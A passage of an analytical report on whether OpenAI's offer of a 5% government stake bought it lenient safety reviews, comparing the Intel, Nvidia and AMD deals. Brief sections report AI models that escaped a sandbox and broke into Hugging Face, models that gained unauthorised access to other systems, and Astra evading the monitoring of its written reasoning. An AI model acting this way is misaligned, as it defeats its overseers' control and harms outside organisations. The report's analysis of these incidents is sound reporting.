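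About a week later David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, offered to release $8.9 billion in grants Intel had already won if the company gave the government about a tenth of its shares. According to Intel's notes of the call, he told its chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" (WIRED's reporting on a lawsuit, quoted in Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also suggested that the administration's goodwill could be valuable to Intel, for example in its dealings with customers.

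According to the minutes of Intel's board, the proposed terms were not "attractive to the company". The directors approved the deal two days later, and Intel signed it with the Commerce Department on 22 August (Intel, 2025). Lutnick then released a video of Tan welcoming the government as a shareholder, and some employees reportedly joked that it looked like a hostage video.

The government got 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake, according to Intel's announcement. The government has no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. The deal also removed the profit-sharing and repayment terms attached to Intel's earlier $2.2 billion in grants.

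The government got its Intel shares for less than the market price, so by the next day it had a paper gain of $1.9 billion (Price and Liedtke, 2025, *Trump’s Intel deal has already given the government a $1.9 billion gain*). Trump said the country had paid nothing for the shares, while Intel called the deal an $8.9 billion investment. The government did hand over $8.9 billion, but it had already awarded Intel that money without asking for shares.

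The deal was openly a quid pro quo in which Intel gave shares to get its grants. The dispute is over whether Intel had a real choice. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the board and the Commerce Department in March 2026, calling the deal an "extortionary" seizure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement. A court hearing is due on 10 December 2026.

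### What Intel gained from having the government as an owner

Trump went from demanding Tan's resignation to promoting Intel. In June 2026 he announced that Apple had agreed to build chips with Intel, and Intel's shares jumped although neither company had confirmed a deal (James, 2026, *Trump says Apple has agreed to 'build' chips with Intel*). Lutnick had already been asking other technology companies to consider Intel.

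This support may have had little to do with ownership. Intel is the only US-based company that can make advanced chips, so the government had a security reason to find it customers. Mallaby pointed out that officials could have helped Intel without taking shares. The stake also came with $8.9 billion in grants, so it is hard to tell how much government ownership alone helped Intel.

The shares rose from $20.47 to a record close of $140.94 on 22 June 2026. By 27 November they had fallen to $57.40, leaving the stake worth almost $25 billion, still about 2.8 times what the government had put in. Trump's support cannot explain most of these swings. Phillips notes that two other chip companies, Arm and Marvell, also reached records in June and had lost more than half their value by November.

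Trump may also have a personal interest in Intel's share price. Roytburg reports that ethics filings show accounts in his name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says a trust run by his children manages his assets. A rule against officials owning shares in the same companies as the government would remove this conflict, but it would not stop a president from wanting political credit for a rising price.

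Intel's experience suggests that a company can gain a powerful promoter by giving the government shares. It is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would get easier safety reviews, because officials do not test Intel's chips for dangerous abilities before the company sells them.

### Nvidia and AMD paid for permission to sell

The government's deals with the AI chip designers Nvidia and AMD are closer to the situation OpenAI faced because they involved a national security restriction. The government had used export controls to stop Nvidia selling its H20 chip to China. It lifted them only after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from those sales, according to Axios' *Trump's drag on corporate America* (2025). AMD made a similar deal.

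Nvidia had sold no H20 chips to China in the latest quarter, and its chief financial officer said sales could reach $5 billion in the next one if the restrictions went away. The government's 15% of that would be $750 million, but it would get nothing if it kept the ban. This is a more direct conflict of interest than a 5% shareholding, because the payment depends entirely on the government allowing the sales.

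Nvidia's agreement to pay did not make the H20 chip less useful to China's armed forces, so if the chip was too dangerous to sell before the deal, it was still too dangerous afterward. Officials may instead have decided that the chip was safe enough and asked for the money as an extra. In that case, they made Nvidia pay for permission it should have received for free.

In December 2025 Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China. Fortune (2025) saw the decision as a sign of how close Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had become to the president. It also noted concerns that China would find ways to use the chips against American interests.

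| Company | What it gave or suggested | What it got | Was one a condition of the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of its shares | $8.9 billion in grants it had already won | Yes |
| Nvidia and AMD | 15% of revenue from certain chips sold to China | Permission to sell them | Yes |
| OpenAI | 5% of its shares, if other labs did the same | Nothing, according to published reports | No sign of this |

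The two earlier deals show that the administration was willing to trade with companies over matters it controlled, and Lutnick's department was involved in both. Altman could reasonably have expected officials to welcome an offer of shares. But the earlier deals had stated terms, and nobody has reported any for OpenAI.

### Would equal stakes prevent favouritism?

One investor called OpenAI's offer a "political move." David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud computing network io.net, told Axios that a stake would give one AI company "a government stamp of approval" while smaller developers struggled to afford computing power. Sherman has a commercial reason to object, because io.net sells computing power outside the large cloud providers, but customers might well see a government stake as an endorsement.

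Altman's plan for every leading lab to give 5% addresses much of this concern. If the government owned the same share of OpenAI and Anthropic, it would have less reason to favour either. A delay might even cost it nothing overall, because customers who could not get OpenAI's model might buy Anthropic's, and the gain on one stake would offset the loss on the other.

But equal stakes would make the government care more about rules that affect every lab. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $1.8 trillion in June. A safety rule that cut both companies' values by 1% would cost a 5% holder about $909 million, more than twice the loss from delaying OpenAI alone. Axios noted that owning stakes would give the government a reason to help AI companies grow, which Trump's policies already favoured. A stake might therefore change little under Trump and have more effect on a later president who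 wanted stricter rules.

Equal stakes would also leave out companies that had not joined the fund. A start-up outside it would have its model reviewed by a government that owned part of all its main competitors. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, warns of this kind of conflict in *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, noting that a government investing in one firm may also regulate the whole industry, for example through export controls.

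### Removing votes and separating the fund

Kalash (2026), a fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, sees some merit in public stakes but warns in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that companies could use them to buy "political indulgence". Giving up a little equity might be cheaper for them than tough regulation or a competition case. Kalash also sets out a fuller list of safeguards.

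Kalash would limit or suspend the government's votes and put the shares in a separate fund, outside any department that regulates AI companies or buys from them. Companies would get no immunity from competition law, no waiver of liability for harm and no special treatment in safety reviews or government contracts. The government would also make clear that it would not automatically rescue a failing company.

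Giving the government non-voting shares would make it harder for officials to run OpenAI, but would do little to prevent lenient reviews, because a shareholder without votes still gains when the price rises. Intel also shows how much influence a "passive" owner can have. Before announcing a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, Tan called Lutnick, who approved, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). Chief executives often consult large shareholders, but unlike most of them, the government also controls export licences.

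A separate fund would help more, because the people reviewing models would not be responsible for the fund's returns. The plans under discussion in June did not clearly provide this separation. Bessent and Lutnick each had a preference for where the shares would be held, and both took part in the GPT-5.6 review. Lutnick's department also holds the government's Intel shares. Congress could put the AI shares under independent managers, but the president would still oversee the reviewing departments and could want a high share price.

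Outside checks would make abuse easier to detect. When Congress created a $700 billion rescue fund during the 2008 financial crisis, it provided for a special inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits. Roytburg found that the Trump administration has made about 30 investment deals worth $26.7 billion without publishing a single list of them. The rescue investments were also temporary. Patterson recalled that the government sold its last AIG shares around 2012 and last General Motors shares around 2013. A fund meant to pay citizens for generations would make the conflict of interest last much longer.

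Even auditors who could trace every share would struggle to tell whether officials had reviewed OpenAI's models too leniently unless the government published its testing standards and results. It published neither for GPT-5.6.

### Would a tax avoid the conflict?

A tax would give the public a share of AI companies' success without making the government an owner. Axios describes several versions, including a percentage of pre-tax income, a tax on tokens, and the robot tax Bill Gates proposed in 2017. Gates wanted to tax a robot that replaced a worker much as the government taxes the worker's income. Such a tax could also slow automation.

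The government already has a financial interest in profitable companies through the 21% federal corporate income tax. If OpenAI made $100 in taxable profit, the government would collect $21. A 5% stake in the remaining $79 would be worth just under $4, so the government's existing claim on OpenAI's future profits is about five times as large as the one Altman suggested adding. If a financial interest were enough to corrupt reviews, the government would already have this problem with every profitable company it regulates.

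Taxes are less likely than shares to influence a review because they apply to many companies and have no daily price that a president can boast about. Some conflict would remain, because a token tax, for example, would bring in less money whenever officials delayed a popular model.

One clear advantage of shares is that the public would benefit if OpenAI became far more valuable, which could happen long before it made a taxable profit. The public would also lose if the shares fell. Intel's decline after June cut the value of the government's stake in that company by about $36 billion in five months.

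### More power over the companies

Ownership could also make the government too demanding. In R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*, Adam Thierer argues that the stake would give politicians more leverage over "what AI models produce" and encourage companies to please officials instead of customers. For example, an official might press OpenAI to change how ChatGPT answers questions about an election, a request unrelated to cybersecurity.

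A 5% holder could not order such a change, even if its shares carried votes. But it could threaten to sell its shares, which might lower the price and alarm other investors. OpenAI would also find it harder to ignore a call from an official who both represented a shareholder and could delay its next model. The government could already delay models in June 2026, so a stake would add to its existing leverage.

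Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, was wary of government stakes partly because of what Democrats might do with them. The government would keep the shares after an election, so a company that gave them to please one president might have to deal with another who wanted very different things. To address this, Kalash proposes setting rules on content and safety through general laws, enforced by independent regulators and courts. No such law covered GPT-5.6, so OpenAI had to negotiate directly with the officials who might have ended up in charge of its shares.

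## Was OpenAI treated better after the proposal became public?

There is little sign that OpenAI was treated better after the proposal became public. If it had been trading shares for easier treatment, it should have made progress towards a deal in the months after the FT report and gained some advantage over competitors that had offered no shares. No deal appears to have followed, and Anthropic, which has not been reported to have offered equity, got its main public model back before OpenAI could release GPT-5.6. OpenAI did release a far more dangerous model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, but only after holding it back itself for weeks.

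### What became of the 5% proposal?

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the White House appears to have announced an agreement or a fund, or to have publicly rejected the proposal.

The latest official evidence is the Congressional Research Service briefing of 28 August, which found no public details of the White House's discussions as of July. The only bill it describes for transferring AI companies' shares is Sanders's, which predates the FT report. On 24 August, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) still treated a fund as an idea to debate. Trump had told the Treasury and Commerce departments in 2025 to draft plans for a national wealth fund, so officials there had had plenty of time to think about where shares might go.

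OpenAI's public priorities had also changed. On 9 September its global affairs chief set out the company's policy agenda in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He asked for mandatory national safety rules, more state laws, and shared standards among companies and countries, but did not mention a government stake or a public wealth fund. He was writing about safety, so OpenAI may not have dropped the idea. Still, he was urging Congress to pass laws before it adjourned, and the stake would probably have needed legislation too.

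The lack of a deal weakens the quid pro quo claim but doesn't refute it, because a promise can win goodwill long before it is kept. But the administration moved much faster when it wanted shares in Intel. Trump asked for 10% of that company on 11 August 2025 and had a signed deal by 22 August. If officials did OpenAI a favour in July 2026 in return for 5%, they had still received no shares five months later.

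### Did Anthropic have to offer shares?

Anthropic and OpenAI each had a powerful model under restriction in June. Quartz reported that OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 equal in capability to Anthropic's Mythos 5. A source told Axios at the time that the government was treating all "models of that caliber" this way.

Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public in the first place, so Fable 5 is the better comparison:

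| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Export controls led to a worldwide shutdown | About 20 organisations could use it |
| Duration | 19 days, ending 1 July | 13 days, ending 9 July |
| Steps before release | New safeguards and promises of earlier access for testers | Government testing and "many changes" |
| Reported offer of shares | None | 5%, with no agreement |

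OpenAI had an easier time than Anthropic. It got a request and a phone call, while Anthropic got a letter threatening criminal penalties. But this difference predates the FT report. Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5 two days before the report appeared, and Altman had told his staff on 25 June to expect a general release a couple of weeks after the preview. GPT-5.6 came out about when he said it would, so news of the stake did not noticeably speed up the release.

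However, officials knew about the stake proposal before the press reported it. Altman had been pitching the idea since early 2025, and any goodwill it earned could already have helped OpenAI in June. Anthropic's quarrel with the military could equally explain why officials were harsher with that company. With only two companies to compare, there is no good way to separate these explanations.

Trump named Anthropic, along with OpenAI and xAI, when he talked about government stakes on 5 June, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). But the article also described Anthropic as "sitting it out", which fits the Washington Examiner's report that the company had held no talks about equity.

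Anthropic had been in a worse position than OpenAI, and it had got its model back by adding safeguards, without giving up any shares. OpenAI might still have thought an offer would help, but it did not need one to get through the process.

### New rules in August

In early July, the government and the companies were negotiating access to new models "case-by-case, in real time", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. That changed in early August, when the White House finished the testing framework that Trump had called for in the June 2 order.

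Altman had a chance to influence the testing process. He met Bessent and Lutnick around the beginning of August, while the government was asking the industry for its views, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters. Bessent and Lutnick had also discussed what to do with any AI shares, but there is no report that the stake came up at the meeting. Other companies also had access to officials, who went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, according to Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune.

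The White House decided not to publish the framework, but Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes it, based on sources who attended or heard about the meetings. The framework covers closed models (those outsiders cannot download) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Open models are exempt. The government can review a covered model for up to 30 days before release. During that time, the company must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs.

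These reported terms are the same whether or not a company has offered shares. But the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and the threshold for a covered model is classified. An official who wanted to help OpenAI could rule that a model falls below the threshold or finish a review in one week instead of four, and a competitor couldn't tell. Even the companies at the August briefings still had questions about how long a review would take and who would see their models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

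The June 2 order requires officials to protect the confidential information and intellectual property of companies that submit models (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That makes some secrecy reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the general rules have to be secret. A White House official told Axios that the rules being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

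### How did the government review GPT-6 Astra?

Astra was OpenAI's next major model and its first big release under the new framework. OpenAI slowed its release before any reported government request. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber ability, its top rating, and that it would expand testing before any release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

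OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra could turn the bugs it found in a well-defended browser into a complete attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI's long account of the delay describes its own safety work and does not mention a government review.

The next day, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, Altman confirmed that there had been one. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, he called it a "productive process" and said that it was voluntary, but that "we of course did it." On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and said in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT users would get it "over the coming days".

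The review's start date is not public, so its length is unknown. The White House knew about Astra's possible rating by 7 August, 27 days before the release. Officials may have used nearly all of the 30 days allowed, or only a few. Even a long review might not have delayed the release, because OpenAI was spending those weeks strengthening its safeguards anyway.

The rollout gives a slightly better reason to suspect leniency. OpenAI planned to take Astra from a limited launch to all paying users within days, faster than GPT-5.6, although Astra was more dangerous. There is also no report of officials approving Astra's customers one at a time. Officials had grounds to ask for more time, since OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the systems monitoring its written reasoning when testers told it to.

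On the other hand, OpenAI had made the public version much less useful to attackers. Astra refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, code that demonstrates an attack, and at launch only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI warned that the new safeguards might interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). These precautions could explain a quicker rollout without favouritism.

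Altman had predicted in July that the next review would go more smoothly, and his relations with Lutnick did look smoother. Lutnick interviewed him on stage at the G20 meeting, ten weeks after their tense phone call about GPT-5.6. But Lutnick also shared a stage there with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, so Altman was not the only chief executive to get such attention.

### Did Anthropic and Google face tougher reviews?

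Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos the day Astra was released. Anthropic had been in conflict with the military since before Mythos came out, and a Pentagon ban does not decide what the public can buy, so the timing does not by itself show that the government was rewarding OpenAI and punishing Anthropic.

Anthropic was still releasing new models. OpenAI's launch page for Astra includes results for Fable 5.1, a successor to Fable 5. Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability, and Astra scored 61.2. The government had evidently not stopped Anthropic from competing with OpenAI's best model.

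However, Fable 5.1 may have been easier to approve. OpenAI reports that it scored 30.4% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That is almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.3%. Astra scored 42.4%. If officials spent less time on Fable 5.1, they might have been less worried about it.

Google would be a useful comparison because it had not agreed to give up shares and does not appear to have lost access to a model in June. But the government has not said which of Google's models counted as covered, how long officials had them or what changes they requested, and it hasn't published these details for Anthropic's later models either. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra's review was unusually short or its terms unusually generous.

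### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to improve security.

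In June, Lutnick imposed controls on Anthropic over a jailbreak whose results weaker models could reproduce. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, yet there is no sign that he sent OpenAI a letter like the one Anthropic received. This is probably the best argument that OpenAI got special treatment after the FT report.

Anthropic also had incidents that summer, though, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other systems after they were accidentally connected to the internet during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). No new ban on Anthropic seems to have followed. Export controls would also have been a poor remedy in both cases, because they restrict who can use a model and do little to make a developer's own tests safer.

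The break-in makes Astra's review harder to interpret because it gave officials a reason to be strict with OpenAI and gave OpenAI a reason to slow down without being asked. Even if someone in the administration had meant to go easy on the company because of the stake, doing so in August would have been awkward. An ordinary review of Astra therefore wouldn't rule out an earlier understanding.

OpenAI also changed its position on regulation. Lehane's September agenda would require companies to promptly notify any organisation whose security controls their models had bypassed without permission, if the models had gained material access to its protected systems or confidential information. This would apply even if the models had done no damage. Lehane also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. A company with a private arrangement in Washington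 would have less need for binding rules, although critics say such rules help the largest labs by making it harder for smaller competitors to keep up.

### The FTC inquiry and the September accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, investigated OpenAI as well as Anthropic. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies in an inquiry that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

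The subpoena is evidence that the stake offer did not protect OpenAI across the government. It is much weaker evidence of how the Commerce Department and the Treasury treated the company. Their leaders dealt with Altman over both the stake and GPT-5.6, and they could have favoured OpenAI while the FTC investigated it.

The White House also asked several companies for the same commitments. On 29 September AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). By 3 December OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

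OpenAI did not get a later deadline than the others for suggesting a 5% stake. It may not have wanted one, since Lehane had called for independent safety assessments three weeks before the accord.
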